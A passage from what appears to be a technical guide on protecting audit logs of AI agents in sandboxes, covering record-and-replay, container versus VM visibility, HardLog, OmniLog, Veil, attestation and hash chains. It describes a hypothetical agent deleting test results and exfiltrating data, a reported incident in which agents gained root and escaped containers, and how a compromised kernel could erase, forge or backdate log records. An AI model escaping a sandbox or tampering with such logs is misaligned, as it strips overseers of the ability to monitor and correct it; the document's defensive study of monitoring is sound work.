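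They argued that the hypervisor could be trusted because it is small and has a simple interface. Some hypervisors of the time had about 30,000 lines of code, so they came much closer than Linux to meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify the mechanism completely. The argument is weaker for a hypervisor that depends on a full operating system on the host, as Livewire's did and many current ones do. However, a guest normally reaches only a small part of that system, so an intruder inside the guest may be unable to exploit a flaw elsewhere in it.

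### ReVirt and replay

A recorder that logs only selected events can miss one that later matters. ReVirt, a research system from 2002, avoided this problem by recording enough to replay everything the virtual machine had done, instruction by instruction. An investigator could decide afterwards what to look for.

This takes less storage than one might expect because most of a processor's work is predictable. If a program adds the same two numbers again, it gets the same answer. ReVirt therefore started from a copy of the virtual disk, made while the machine was off, and logged only what running the machine again would not reproduce. The log included network packets, key presses, clock readings and the exact moment of each interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work. ReVirt didn't need to log reads from the virtual disk, because the replayed machine would write the same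 data there again.

For each interrupt, ReVirt recorded the address of the current instruction and the number of branches (jumps in the program) since the previous interrupt. The address alone would not identify when the interrupt occurred, because a program in a loop returns to the same instruction many times. The program must take a branch between any two visits, so the address and the count together identify one point in the run. During replay, ReVirt delivered the interrupt at that point.

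In one test, ReVirt replayed a session with 15 million system calls and 55,000 virtual interrupts. Extra checks compared the processor's registers at every system call and interrupt with those from the original run and found no differences.

ReVirt's developers measured its cost on a computer with one processor.

| Workload | Time added by the virtual machine | Further time added by logging | Compressed log per day |
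|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering an image | 1% | 0% | 0.04 GB |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 58% | 8% | 0.08 GB |
| Compiling it from a network file server | 44% | 7% | 1.2 GB |
| Running a web server | 13% | 4% | 1.4 GB |
| One day of desktop use | Not noticeable | Not noticeable | 0.2 GB |

Together, the two overheads made the compilation take about 71% longer than it would have without a virtual machine. Most of the slowdown came from the unusual virtual machine ReVirt used, and current processors have hardware support that makes virtual machines much faster. Logging itself added little overhead. The log grew faster when the machine received a lot of network data, so an agent that downloads several gigabytes of packages would add a similar amount to it.

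With such a log from the build repair, an investigator could replay the machine to the moment before the deletion, stop it and read `results.xml`. They could then continue to the outside connection and read the data before `curl` encrypted it. Even if the original encryption keys no longer exist, the replayed machine generates the same keys because it receives the same unpredictable inputs. Running new commands inside the replayed machine changes it, so the investigator has to return to an earlier copy before continuing the replay.

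Replay also avoids the problem that *AgentLoupe* described, where an agent given the same request twice takes different actions. The replayed machine receives the model's original response from the log, along with all the other packets, so there is no new call to the model. Replay may also be much faster than the original run because it skips idle time. ReVirt replayed the day of desktop use in about 3% of the original time, and an agent's machine may likewise spend much of its time waiting for the model.

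The replay stays accurate even after an intruder takes over the guest's kernel. The developers tested this by restoring an old flaw to the kernel, breaking in through it and replaying the attack. An investigator still has to interpret the guest's memory, but can start from a point before the intruder changed anything and watch each change as it happens.

The log and the disk copy need careful protection because together they can reproduce every password and private file the machine handled. If either is damaged, the replay may stop matching the original from that point on.

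### Several processors and accelerators

ReVirt depended on the guest having only one processor. If two processors share memory, one may read a value just before or after the other changes it, and the rest of the run can depend on which came first. The recorder then has to preserve the order of these accesses as well as the inputs.

Dunlap, Lucchetti and colleagues (2008), in *Execution Replay for Multiprocessor Virtual Machines*, did this with a successor called SMP-ReVirt. At any moment, either all virtual processors could read a given page of memory, or one could read and write it and the others had no access. When a processor needed access it didn't have, the hypervisor stopped it, changed the permissions and logged the order of the change. During replay, the processor gaining access had to wait until the one giving it up reached the point where it had done so in the recording.

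Each of these stops took more than 40,000 processor cycles, compared with about 400 for an ordinary exchange of data between the processors. The hypervisor also had to treat each 4,096-byte page as a unit, so two processors that used different data on the same page could repeatedly interrupt each other. Recording therefore slowed some programs far more than others.

| Workload | Log per day, one processor | Log per day, two processors | Effect on speed with two processors |
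|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix calculation (LU) | 0.24 GB | 3.2 GB | Negligible |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 0.56 GB | 43 GB | Slower than one processor with logging |
| File-server test (dbench) | 0.56 GB | 77 GB | 7.2 times slower than without logging |
| Lighting simulation (radiosity) | 0.23 GB | 88 GB | 8.7 times slower than without logging |

Compiling with four processors was slower still and produced 90 GB of log a day. An operator who needs a replayable build agent would do better to use a single-processor virtual machine, or several if there is enough separate work.

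Later research reduced this overhead, but replay of multiprocessor machines did not become routine. Burtsev, Johnson and colleagues (2016) asked why replay had not become a default part of computer systems, even though it lets an analyst examine a machine's complete state for as long as needed. In *A Couple Of Papers About Commodity Multicore Record And Replay*, O'Callahan (2017) still called efficient replay of parallel programs on ordinary hardware a "holy-grail research problem". He considered SMP-ReVirt and DoublePlay the best work so far, but noted that DoublePlay would at least double the computing resources needed to run programs that make good use of several processors.

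Accelerators, such as the graphics processors that run AI models, cause a related problem because they can write to the machine's memory without involving the main processor. Dunlap and colleagues point out that such writes make even a single-processor machine behave like a multiprocessor. They solved this by having the hypervisor reserve the relevant memory for the device until it finished each request. This works for a disk because the hypervisor can interpret the request and the guest has no reason to access the memory in the meantime.

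A graphics processor often meets neither condition. Operators commonly assign one directly to a guest, so the hypervisor doesn't handle its individual commands. Programs may also share memory with it while it is still computing. The host can record which guest had the device and for how long, but it can't replay the work. Many agents can avoid this problem because their model runs on another company's machines and its responses arrive over the network, but an agent that trains models inside its own sandbox can't avoid it.

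### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

The sandbox determines which of these records the host can make. An ordinary container gives the host the most detailed record, because the host's kernel handles the script's system calls.

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It is an ordinary program from the host's point of view, and it carries out most of the container's system calls itself. gVisor can send events such as system calls and new processes to a monitoring program outside the sandbox, and Falco can read them. In the build repair, these events can include the deletion and the process that requested it.

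A recorder in the host's kernel logs the same container differently. If the build directory is shared with the host, the recorder logs a deletion by gVisor rather than by `rm`. If the directory is private to the sandbox, gVisor may keep the changes in memory or in one large file, so the host's kernel has no deletion to log. gVisor also normally uses its own networking code, so the host receives packets instead of a `connect` call. An operator who moves agents from ordinary containers to gVisor without changing the audit rules could lose the log entries for both the deletion and the connection.

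Firecracker, developed by Amazon Web Services, runs small virtual machines that start quickly and have very few virtual devices. An operator can give each agent its own virtual machine with a separate guest kernel. The whole virtual machine appears on the host as one process, so an eBPF sensor there can't record commands run inside it, such as `rm` or `curl`, as processes, although it may detect the virtual machine trying to do something unusual on the host. The host's most useful records are the packets from the machine's virtual network card and the changes to its virtual disk.

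| Sandbox | Host's evidence of the deletion | Host's evidence of the connection | After the agent takes over the kernel that serves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The process and file path | The process and destination | The agent controls the host's recorder too |
| gVisor | The process and file path, from gVisor's events | The process and destination from gVisor's events, and packets | gVisor's events are unreliable, but the host can still record packets |
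| Small virtual machine | Changed disk blocks | Packets | The host can still record both |

Small virtual machines also make it easier to attribute actions to agents. If each agent has its own virtual disk and network card, the host can trace every block and packet to the right agent, even though it can't identify the process responsible.

The operator can recover the missing detail by running Linux Audit or an eBPF sensor inside the virtual machine and sending its records to the host. Those records are reliable until the agent takes over the guest's kernel. After that, the auditor can still check them against the host's own record of packets and disk changes, as Livewire's lie detector does in principle. If the guest's log contains one outside connection and the host recorded two, the auditor has good reason to distrust the guest's log. The comparison could also expose a falsified tool call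 like those at OpenAI, if the hidden command used the network or changed the disk.

Some virtual machine software can share a host directory with the guest instead of providing only a virtual disk. The guest then requests files by name, so the host can log the deletion of `results.xml` without reconstructing it from disk writes. This exposes more of the host's software to requests from the guest, so the operator gives up some isolation for a clearer record.

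### Guests that hide their contents from the host

If the guest encrypts its disk, the hypervisor receives only encrypted blocks. It can still record when the guest wrote them and how many there were, but it can't extract file names or contents. Similarly, `curl` normally encrypts data before it reaches the virtual network card, so the host can record the traffic's destination address, time and volume, but not its contents.

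Even when an ordinary virtual machine encrypts its data, programs need the unencrypted data in memory while they use it. Introspection can read that memory, and replay can reproduce it. An operator who controls the guest's setup can instead encrypt the virtual disk on the host. This still protects the stored data from theft, but lets the hypervisor record each block before encrypting it.

Confidential virtual machines also prevent the hypervisor from reading the guest's private memory. They use processor features such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which encrypt that memory and protect the guest's registers. The hypervisor can still start and stop the guest and handle its packets. Introspection from the host fails by design, and so does replay of the kind ReVirt used, because the hypervisor can no longer inspect and control the guest's execution closely enough.

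This makes sense for a company that rents machines from a cloud provider it doesn't fully trust. But to audit an agent in that machine, the company has to put the detailed recorder inside the guest, where an agent at level 3 can reach it. Attestation can show which software the guest started with, but not what the agent did afterwards. An operator who owns the host and is mainly concerned about the agent will usually get better evidence from an ordinary virtual machine.

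### The compromised parent machine at OpenAI

The hypervisor is no longer independent at level 4, when the intruder controls the hypervisor or the host. Cloud systems often run containers inside virtual machines, so which machine counts as the host depends on where the agent starts.

OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, describes such a case. OpenAI's research service gave each run its own container. On 9 July, an agent working on an ExploitGym task obtained root access, the highest administrator rights, in its sandbox's parent virtual machine. Later that night, a second agent independently did the same.

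The sandbox ran inside the parent virtual machine, so administrator rights on the parent gave the agents more privilege than anything inside the sandbox. Moving the transcript or a kernel log from the sandbox to the parent machine would have protected it from an agent confined to the sandbox, but after 9 July the two agents could have reached it there. The report doesn't say where OpenAI kept its logs, or that either agent altered a log on the parent machine.

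The parent machine was still a guest of the hypervisor underneath it. Nothing in OpenAI's account of 9 July suggests that the agents controlled that hypervisor, so a hypervisor-level record of the parent machine's packets and disk writes would have remained independent of the agents. The second agent next tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls initially blocked the connection. A log of that blocked attempt could also have survived if the operator had kept it outside the parent machine.

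Ten days later, other agents used a publicly known flaw in a Linux kernel to escape a container and gain root access on the machine beneath it. On 20 July, OpenAI required all workloads in that research service to use small virtual machines. Its later plan adds sensors on the hosts to detect privilege escalation and other suspicious behaviour. Those sensors can help detect an escape, but OpenAI would also need to collect records inside the virtual machines to log individual processes there.

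OpenAI also reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. Reinstalling removes an intruder's changes but normally destroys local logs too. Where a hypervisor is available, an operator can first pause the virtual machine and save its memory and disk without relying on any program inside it. That copy should go to a system the agent has never been able to control, since the agent may already have reached the host.

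## Protecting records between the event and safe storage

In the build repair, the kernel may correctly record the deletion of `results.xml`, but the auditor may still never receive the record. Records wait in the recorder's buffer before they go to storage. If the buffer is full, the recorder may discard a record. An intruder who takes over the kernel can change or erase records that are still waiting.

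A buffer can overflow even without an intruder. Suppose it holds 10,000 records, programs produce 20,000 events a second, and the collector can store only 15,000 a second. The buffer fills after two seconds, and from then on the recorder loses 5,000 records a second. Doubling the buffer delays the first loss by another two seconds but doesn't reduce the rate of loss.

A larger buffer also makes records wait longer. A record entering a full buffer of 10,000 records waits about two thirds of a second, and one entering a full buffer of 20,000 waits twice as long. Enlarging the buffer to survive short bursts therefore leaves more records for an intruder to erase.

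### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between an event and the moment its record is out of an intruder's reach. To estimate how many records are at risk, multiply the rate of events by the length of the window. With 20,000 events a second and a delay of 15 milliseconds:

20,000 × 0.015 = 300 records

If a collector sends its records away every ten seconds, as many as 200,000 are at risk.

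Three hundred records may be a tiny part of a day's log, but they cover the moments just before the takeover and are the most likely to show how the intruder gained control. Intruders also tamper with logs. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a press report that forensic analysts found signs of log tampering in 72% of their investigations.

To close the window completely, the kernel has to delay each event until its record is safe. This is slow with ordinary storage. Ahmad and colleagues found that sending a single 512-byte message over USB 3.0 took about 90 microseconds, while sending a block 2,000 times as large took only about 4.4 milliseconds, because most of the time for a small message is spent setting up the transfer. At 20,000 events a second, sending every record separately would take 1.8 seconds for each second of work. Sending records in batches of 2,000 would reduce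 that to 44 milliseconds, but each batch would take a tenth of a second to fill.

The designer therefore has to make programs wait until their records are safely stored or accept an exposure window, during which an attacker can tamper with unprotected records. Waiting protects the last record before a takeover, but it slows the agent, and the machine has to stop if the storage can't take more records. Accepting a window keeps the machine fast, but records from the last moments before a takeover may be lost. A recorder can also protect critical events sooner than others, as eAudit does.

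### When one busy process crowds out the others

In most collectors, all processes share the same route to storage. Jiang and colleagues studied what happens when one process produces far more events than the collector can handle. The collector may then discard records from every process, including those that produce few events. In the build repair, a parallel test suite could cause the collector to lose the only record of the deletion.

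The researchers generated system calls at increasing rates on machines with one to 32 processor cores. They also ran a realistic test on a 16-core server that hosted a busy social networking site and a small static one. In each of 120 trials, the small site opened an outside connection of the kind an intruder might use, and the researchers checked whether the collector had recorded it.

| Collector | Events lost, 1 core | Events lost, 32 cores | Trials with no record of the connection |
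|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31% | 98.5% | 120 of 120 |
| LTTng, a Linux tracing tool | 0% | 71.9% | 107 of 120 |
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | Nearly all | 120 of 120 |
| NoDrop | 0% | 0% | 0 of 120 |

The loss percentages are for virtual machines, but physical machines gave similar results. Adding cores increased the losses because programs could produce more events, while Sysdig and LTTng still collected them with a single thread. Linux Audit lost nearly all events once the busy process reached 1% of its highest rate. Sekar and colleagues had instead seen Linux Audit slow programs down severely, another possible result of the same overload.

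Giving each site a fixed share of the processor barely helped. Sysdig still missed the connection in 115 of the 120 trials, because the busy site stayed within its share and the collector handled both sites' events together. Even with the largest buffers the test machines could support, Sysdig lost 88% of events, LTTng 52% and Linux Audit 99% at the highest rates. Filtering out redundant events inside the kernel was too slow, because the filter could process only about 2,000 events a second per core, while the busy process could easily produce 100,000.

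Another approach is to give the collector as much processor time as it needs. This avoids losses, but a program that generates many records slows the others on the machine. In tests, collectors of this kind slowed three common server programs by as much as 59.1% on average. On a machine running several agents, one agent's build might generate enough records to slow all the others.

NoDrop, the recorder that Jiang and colleagues built, charges the logging work to the process that causes it. It works as follows:

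1. The kernel carries out a system call and puts the record in a buffer that belongs to the calling thread.
2. If the buffer has room, the thread continues.
3. If the buffer is full, or the thread is about to exit, the kernel pauses the thread and runs a small piece of logging code in its place.
4. The logging code processes the records, and the kernel counts the time against the thread.
5. The thread resumes with an empty buffer.

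A process that makes a million calls must spend its own processor time logging them, so it slows itself down. It can't push another process's records out of a buffer because each thread has its own. In the tests, NoDrop slowed the three server programs by 4.0% on average, however busy the other process was.

Across a wider set of programs, NoDrop added an average of 6.58% to running time over Linux without a recorder, and 6.30% less than Sysdig did. However, a single-threaded test of file operations, which matter for builds, took 19% to 31% longer with NoDrop. Sysdig slowed this test much less on a 32-core machine because its collector could use an idle core, whereas with NoDrop the program always does the logging work itself.

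NoDrop's logging code runs inside the memory of the program it records, and an intruder at level 1 already controls that program. NoDrop therefore puts the code at a random address and uses a processor feature called memory protection keys to make it inaccessible while the program's own code is running. The operator has to trust this separation as well as the kernel.

Jiang and colleagues assume that nobody compromises NoDrop's kernel component and leave its protection to other systems, so Zhao and colleagues are too generous in classing NoDrop among tamper-proof loggers. NoDrop also has no limit on how long a record can wait. If a harness makes a few system calls and then waits several minutes for a model's response, its last records could stay in the kernel the whole time. NoDrop solves overload, but an operator worried about an intruder at level 3 needs a different design.

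### HardLog and its separate audit device

HardLog moves records to what Ahmad and colleagues call an audit device, a small computer attached to the machine. Their prototype was a development board with its own processor and storage, connected by USB 3.0, and the parts cost $120. The device accepts new records from the machine but has no command for changing or deleting old ones. Only an administrator with the right cryptographic key can delete records.

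The kernel divides events into two groups. It treats 11 system calls as critical, including those that start a process, run a program or change permissions, because intruders commonly use them to gain control. Another 33 calls, including those for file deletion and network connections, are non-critical. A record then takes this route:

1. The kernel creates the record and puts it in a buffer in the machine's memory.
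2. If the event is critical, the kernel pauses the program and sends everything in the buffer to the device.
3. The device confirms that it has the records, and the kernel lets the event go ahead.
4. If the event is non-critical, the program continues at once, and a separate kernel thread sends the record shortly afterwards.
5. The device writes the records from its own memory to its storage.

In the build repair, starting `rm` is a critical event, so the kernel sends the record of it, and everything recorded before it, to the device before `rm` can run. The deletion is non-critical, so its record waits briefly in a memory buffer. If the kernel hasn't emptied the buffer by the time the script starts `curl`, it does so then.

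Ahmad and colleagues give the longest possible wait for a non-critical record as:

d = 2t + c

Here t is the time to send a full buffer and receive the device's confirmation, and c is a small fixed time for interrupting other work. The factor of two accounts for a record that arrives just after a transfer has started, which has to wait for that transfer and then its own. A 1 MB buffer takes about 6 milliseconds to send, so the two transfers take about 12 milliseconds.

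The developers ran a test of this limit 1,000 times, with 12 threads making system calls as fast as they could. No record waited longer than 15 milliseconds with a 1 MB buffer. The longest wait with a 10 MB buffer was 83 milliseconds. At 20,000 events a second, that would put about 1,660 records at risk instead of 300. HardLog gives the sending thread the highest priority, keeps unrelated interrupts away from it and reserves part of the processor's cache for it, to keep an ordinary program from lengthening the delay.

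When the buffer fills, HardLog makes programs wait until the device has taken the records, rather than discarding any. If the device's own storage is nearly full, the machine blocks every program that would create a new record until an administrator makes room. Ahmad and colleagues consider this unlikely in normal use, because company machines usually produce at most a gigabyte of logs a day, so a 64 GB device would last about two months.

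On eight common programs, HardLog added 6.3% to running time on average, compared with 9.5% for Linux Audit. Redis, a database that makes very frequent system calls, ran 48% slower with HardLog. GNU Octave, a program for scientific calculations, ran slower with HardLog than with Linux Audit because it often started other programs, and each start was a critical event. A build that runs the compiler separately for every source file could have the same problem. The administrator can reclassify such events as non-critical, but their records then have an exposure window too.

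HardLog preserves records but doesn't guarantee immediate access to them. The device has no network connection of its own, so it sends encrypted answers to the administrator through the machine it is recording. A compromised machine can't forge these answers, but it can block them. The administrator then has to recover the machine remotely or go to it in person. The device also confirms records before it has written them to storage, so it needs about a second of backup power to save them if the supply fails.

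Researchers disagree about whether 15 milliseconds is short enough. Ahmad and colleagues argue that taking over a kernel usually involves long sequences of system calls, which easily last more than a few hundred milliseconds, so records of nearly the whole sequence would reach the device. Gandhi and colleagues, who include all three of HardLog's developers, later called 15 milliseconds "still a long time". On their test machine, a simple program took about 5 milliseconds to load into the kernel and overwrite a chosen part of its memory.

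The first measurement covers a whole takeover, including its preparation, while the second covers only the last step. HardLog should therefore preserve most of the evidence, but it can't guarantee records from the final few milliseconds if the intruder gains control through an event that HardLog treats as non-critical.

HardLog suits a laptop or a server that a company owns, because it needs a device plugged into the machine, and an operator who rents a virtual machine normally can't do that. HardLog is a prototype, and Microsoft archived its code, *Hardlog* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022), in August 2025.

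### OmniLog and protection before each event

OmniLog, which Gandhi and colleagues describe, closes the exposure window for every system call. It first copies each record to another part of the machine's memory, which is much faster than a storage device. A trusted program called the monitor controls that part and runs at a higher privilege level than the operating system, so even the kernel can't change the records there.

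1. A program makes a system call, and the kernel creates a compact record of it.
2. The kernel passes the record to the monitor and waits.
3. The monitor copies the record into protected memory and returns control to the kernel.
4. The kernel carries out the system call.
5. A small, separate trusted operating system later writes the records to a drive that the main operating system can't reach.

Gandhi and colleagues built one version of OmniLog for Arm processors and another for x86. In the x86 version, the monitor is part of the hypervisor. This hypervisor has much less to do than Livewire's, for which Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected that stopping a guest at every system call would be too slow. The guest's kernel has already worked out which process made the call and which file it named, so OmniLog's hypervisor only copies the result. The auditor therefore gets file and process names without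 having to reconstruct operating-system objects from raw memory.

On the x86 machine, OmniLog took 5,324 processor cycles to create and protect a record, or just over a microsecond at the processor's top speed. Linux Audit needed about 8,000 cycles just to create a record in ordinary memory. OmniLog saves much of this time by storing values in binary form instead of text. Its records averaged 68 bytes in this test, compared with 348 for Linux Audit. Including occasional waits for the storage drive, OmniLog's average rises to 6,286 cycles. At 20,000 events a second, logging would use about 2.6% of one core's time.

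Each processor core has two protected buffers. While the trusted operating system writes one to the drive, the monitor fills the other. If both are full, the program has to wait. The monitor also intercepts requests to restart or turn off the machine and saves the remaining records first, so an intruder can't erase them with a sudden restart. They would still be lost if someone pulled out the power cable, because the protected memory needs power.

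OmniLog increased running time by an average of 3.2% on Arm and 3.6% on x86, even though it recorded every system call. With the same events selected, Linux Audit added 29.3% and 28.7%. These averages don't support Zhao and colleagues' claim that protection of this kind comes "at a steep cost", though the claim is fairer for some individual programs. SQLite, a database, made more than 550,000 calls a second on each core without logging, but only about 295,000 with OmniLog.

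Recording every call matters because the usual audit rules leave out many of the system calls that exploits use. Gandhi and colleagues collected 164 published examples of kernel exploits and compared their system calls with seven sets of audit rules, including some from official security standards. The best set covered 15.4% of the calls on average. Five of the seven would have recorded nothing for more than 40% of the exploits, so protecting the log promptly would not have helped in those cases.

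OmniLog's monitor stores the record before the system call runs, so the record can't include the call's outcome. An auditor would have firm evidence that `rm` requested the deletion of `results.xml`, but would need a later record to establish that the deletion succeeded. That later record might be false if the intruder took over the kernel in between.

The operator has to trust the processor, the monitor and the small operating system that writes to the drive. The monitor has fewer than 600 lines of new or changed code in each version, but the x86 prototype added it to a full hypervisor and used ordinary Linux as the trusted operating system. This is much more code than Anderson's requirement for a verifiable mechanism allows. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller hypervisor would be better, but no suitable one was publicly available. An intruder at level 4, who controls the hypervisor,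 can alter any record that is still on the machine. Neither prototype lets an administrator retrieve the log remotely, though the design includes a way to do so.

### Veil and the protected layer inside a confidential virtual machine

OmniLog's hypervisor has to read the guest's records, so a company that doesn't trust its cloud provider can't use the x86 version on that provider's machines. In a confidential virtual machine, the recorder has to run inside the guest, and Veil adds a protected layer there to keep the records safe from a compromised kernel.

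*Veil* describes a design that divides the inside of a virtual machine using virtual machine privilege levels, a feature of recent AMD processors. A small security monitor runs at the highest level, and the guest's kernel runs below it. The processor stops the kernel from reading or changing the monitor's reserved memory. If the kernel has to hand over each record and wait for the monitor to copy it, as in OmniLog, an intruder who then takes over the kernel can't erase the copy.

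*Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) reports no discernible slowdown while the protected services are idle, and an overhead of 2% to 64% when they run. That range covers different kinds of protected service, so it doesn't measure the overhead of logging alone. Switching between the privilege levels takes time, so a recorder that has to switch for every system call would probably suit an agent that mostly waits for its model better than one that runs a busy database.

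The provider still controls the processor time, the disk and the power supply. It can't read the protected records or change them in memory unnoticed, but it can stop the virtual machine before the monitor sends them elsewhere. Gandhi and colleagues give this as their reason for not basing OmniLog on AMD's and Intel's confidential computing features, which protect the secrecy and integrity of data but not its availability.

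| Design | Parts the operator has to trust | Delay before a record is protected | Added running time | Main remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoDrop | The kernel, and the logging code inside each process | Until the thread's buffer fills or the thread exits | 6.58% on average | The kernel stays intact |
| HardLog | The audit device, and the kernel until its compromise | None for critical events; up to 15 ms for others | 6.3% on average | The intruder doesn't gain control and erase records within 15 ms |
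| OmniLog | The processor, the monitor and the trusted operating system, and the kernel until its compromise | None | 3.2% on Arm, 3.6% on x86 | The monitor has no serious flaw |
| Veil | The processor and the monitor, and the kernel until its compromise | None if the kernel waits for each copy | 2% to 64% for protected services | The provider keeps the machine running long enough to save the records |

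The percentages come from different programs and machines, so they can't be used to rank the designs. HardLog also recorded only 44 kinds of system call in its tests, while OmniLog recorded every kind.

### Measured boot and remote attestation

These designs assume that the machine started with the right kernel and monitor. An intruder who could replace them before startup would control the log from its first entry. Measured boot lets someone on another computer check whether the kernel or monitor was replaced.

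A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip or protected part of the processor, with registers for these measurements. Software can't write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only add a measurement, and the TPM then calculates:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

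PCR stands for platform configuration register, H is the hash function, and || means that the TPM joins the two values end to end. The register normally starts at zero when the machine does. The firmware, the first software to run, measures the boot loader and adds the result before starting it. The boot loader then measures the kernel and adds that result. With m₁ and m₂ for the two measurements, the register holds:

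H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂)

A different boot loader or kernel would produce a different final value, and so would the same measurements in a different order. An altered kernel can't undo its own measurement, because the boot loader added it to the register before the kernel started. To return the register to the expected value, the kernel would have to find another measurement that produced that value, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Nothing runs before the first piece of firmware to measure it, so the operator has to trust it.

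Measured boot only records what started, whereas Secure Boot refuses unapproved software. An operator can use both.

Remote attestation is the process of proving these measurements to another computer:

1. The auditor's computer sends a random number.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with that number, using a key that never leaves the TPM.
3. The machine returns the signed values and a list of the individual measurements.
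4. The auditor's computer checks the signature, recalculates the registers from the list and compares each measurement with those of approved software.

The random number prevents the machine from sending an old answer. In the build repair, a log server could require a successful check before accepting records from the agent's machine. The check would show that the machine had started with the expected kernel and audit settings, if the operator had included those settings in the measurements.

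A virtual machine usually has a virtual TPM, which the host provides in software. The auditor then has to trust the host, which defeats the purpose of a confidential virtual machine. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes a virtual TPM that runs inside the confidential virtual machine, isolated from both the host and the guest's operating system. The processor signs a report on the software the virtual machine started with, and the virtual TPM's identity is tied to that report.

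Attestation shows what software the machine loaded, but not whether that software is still behaving as intended. Suppose the agent's machine passes the check at 9:00, and the agent takes over the kernel through a flaw at 10:00. When the server requests another attestation at 10:05, the TPM returns the same register values with a genuine signature. The values are the same because the machine did start with the approved kernel, and nothing has measured the kernel's memory since the agent changed it.

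Linux can also measure program files as it opens or runs them, which extends the record beyond startup. These measurements would reveal an unapproved program, such as a new script, if the operator's policy covers it, but not a flaw in an approved program or an attack that exploits the flaw. Frequent attestation has the same limit, since it only shows more recently what the machine loaded.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

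A trusted execution environment is an area that the processor protects from the rest of the system, including the operating system. Examples include confidential virtual machines and Arm's TrustZone, which OmniLog uses in its Arm version. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) uses a trusted execution environment to make tampering detectable rather than to prevent it, while *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) stores the logs of small devices in one.

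EmLog also shows how much speed can depend on the hardware. On a small Arm board, it handled between 430 and 625 log entries a second, which may be enough for a medical sensor but is far too slow for a machine that produces 20,000 events a second.

In 2025, several academic groups showed that the hardware protection of current server processors can fail against someone with physical access. They connected fairly inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and undermined the protection that Intel's and AMD's confidential computing products provide. In some cases they also recovered attestation keys. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, so a valid signature would no longer prove where the software was running.

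Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is consistent with their published threat models, but customers who chose the technology to avoid trusting the provider's staff still depend on the provider's locks, cameras and staff checks. They can also choose to accept attestation only from processors that the provider has identified as being in its own data centres.

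Other research in 2025 and early 2026 found flaws that a malicious host could exploit through software alone. Some affected the integrity of the protected memory. Others were side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through a program's timing or its pattern of memory accesses. The vendors fixed many of the integrity flaws with processor firmware updates. For some side channels, they advised developers to write programs whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secret data. An attestation report normally includes the firmware version, so the auditor's computer should reject machines that lack the necessary updates.

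How much this matters for an agent's log depends on whom the operator distrusts. An agent confined to a virtual machine can't attach equipment to the server, and most of the software attacks require control of the host. If the agent is the main concern, Veil's separation between the monitor and the guest's kernel may still be useful on a processor with known physical weaknesses. The operator has more reason for caution if the log must serve as evidence against the provider, or if the agent might reach level 4.

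### What protected storage can't repair

All of these designs rely on the kernel to create accurate records until someone compromises the kernel. In the audit log from the build repair, `rm` deletes the results file at 412 milliseconds past the second, and `curl` opens the outside connection at 655 milliseconds. Suppose the agent takes over the kernel between these events, at 500 milliseconds.

With HardLog, the record of the deletion reaches the audit device by 427 milliseconds. With OmniLog, it is in protected memory before the deletion starts. The agent can't remove it from either place at 500 milliseconds. With Linux Audit alone, the record may still be in the kernel's queue or in a file on the machine, where the agent can erase it.

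The connection happens after the takeover, so the compromised kernel may send no record of it, or a record with a different address. The audit device and the monitor cannot observe the connection independently, so they store whatever the kernel sends and protect a false record the same way as a true one. Gandhi and colleagues call all entries after the compromise "worthless". Shepherd and colleagues also exclude such entries from EmLog's protection, because an intruder in the kernel can write directly to the queue from which EmLog receives its entries.

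These later entries may still be useful to an investigator. The intruder may not have falsified all of them, and one might lead to evidence on another machine. But the investigator can't use the log to support a conclusion that depends on the later entries being true or complete.

The auditor also has to work out when the takeover happened, which may not be obvious from the log. HardLog's device stores records in the order they arrive, so a forged record with an earlier timestamp would still come after the genuine ones. OmniLog keeps separate buffers for each core, and the auditor merges them by timestamp. The kernel supplies those timestamps, so a compromised kernel could backdate a record to place it among the genuine ones. Before merging, the auditor should check that the timestamps agree with the order in which each core's records were stored.

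For events after the takeover, the auditor needs a record that doesn't depend on the kernel, such as the hypervisor's or a firewall's log of the packets that `curl` sent. If that log shows a connection at 655 milliseconds that is missing from the kernel's log, that would suggest the takeover had happened by then.

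## Cryptography that reveals altered or missing records

HardLog and OmniLog keep stored records out of an intruder's reach, but they need a separate device or protected memory. An operator who has neither can use cryptography to make the log tamper-evident. How well this works depends on who holds the secret keys and whether anyone outside the machine knows how many records to expect.

### Hash chains

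A hash chain ties each record to all the records before it. The logger starts from a fixed value h₀ and calculates a hash for each new record mᵢ:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || mᵢ)

As in measured boot, H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. In this simplified example, a number stands for each record, and H multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the record's number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from zero. An intruder then changes record 2 to name a different file, which changes its number from 42 to 12.

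| Record | Number | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The script starts | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2. `rm` deletes `results.xml` | 42, edited to 12 | 93 | 63 |
| 3. `curl` opens a connection | 65 | 44 | 54 |
| 4. The script exits | 8 | 40 | 70 |

If the intruder edits only record 2, the auditor calculates a hash of 63 but finds 93 in the file. If the intruder also changes the stored hash to 63, record 3 no longer matches.

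However, an intruder who holds the whole file can rebuild the rest of the chain. The file then contains the hashes 17, 63, 54 and 70, and every record matches. A real hash function such as SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because the calculation uses no secret. The auditor can detect the change only by comparing the final hash with a copy of the original final hash, 40, stored elsewhere. With a real hash function, the intruder has no feasible way to edit record 2 and still produce that hash.

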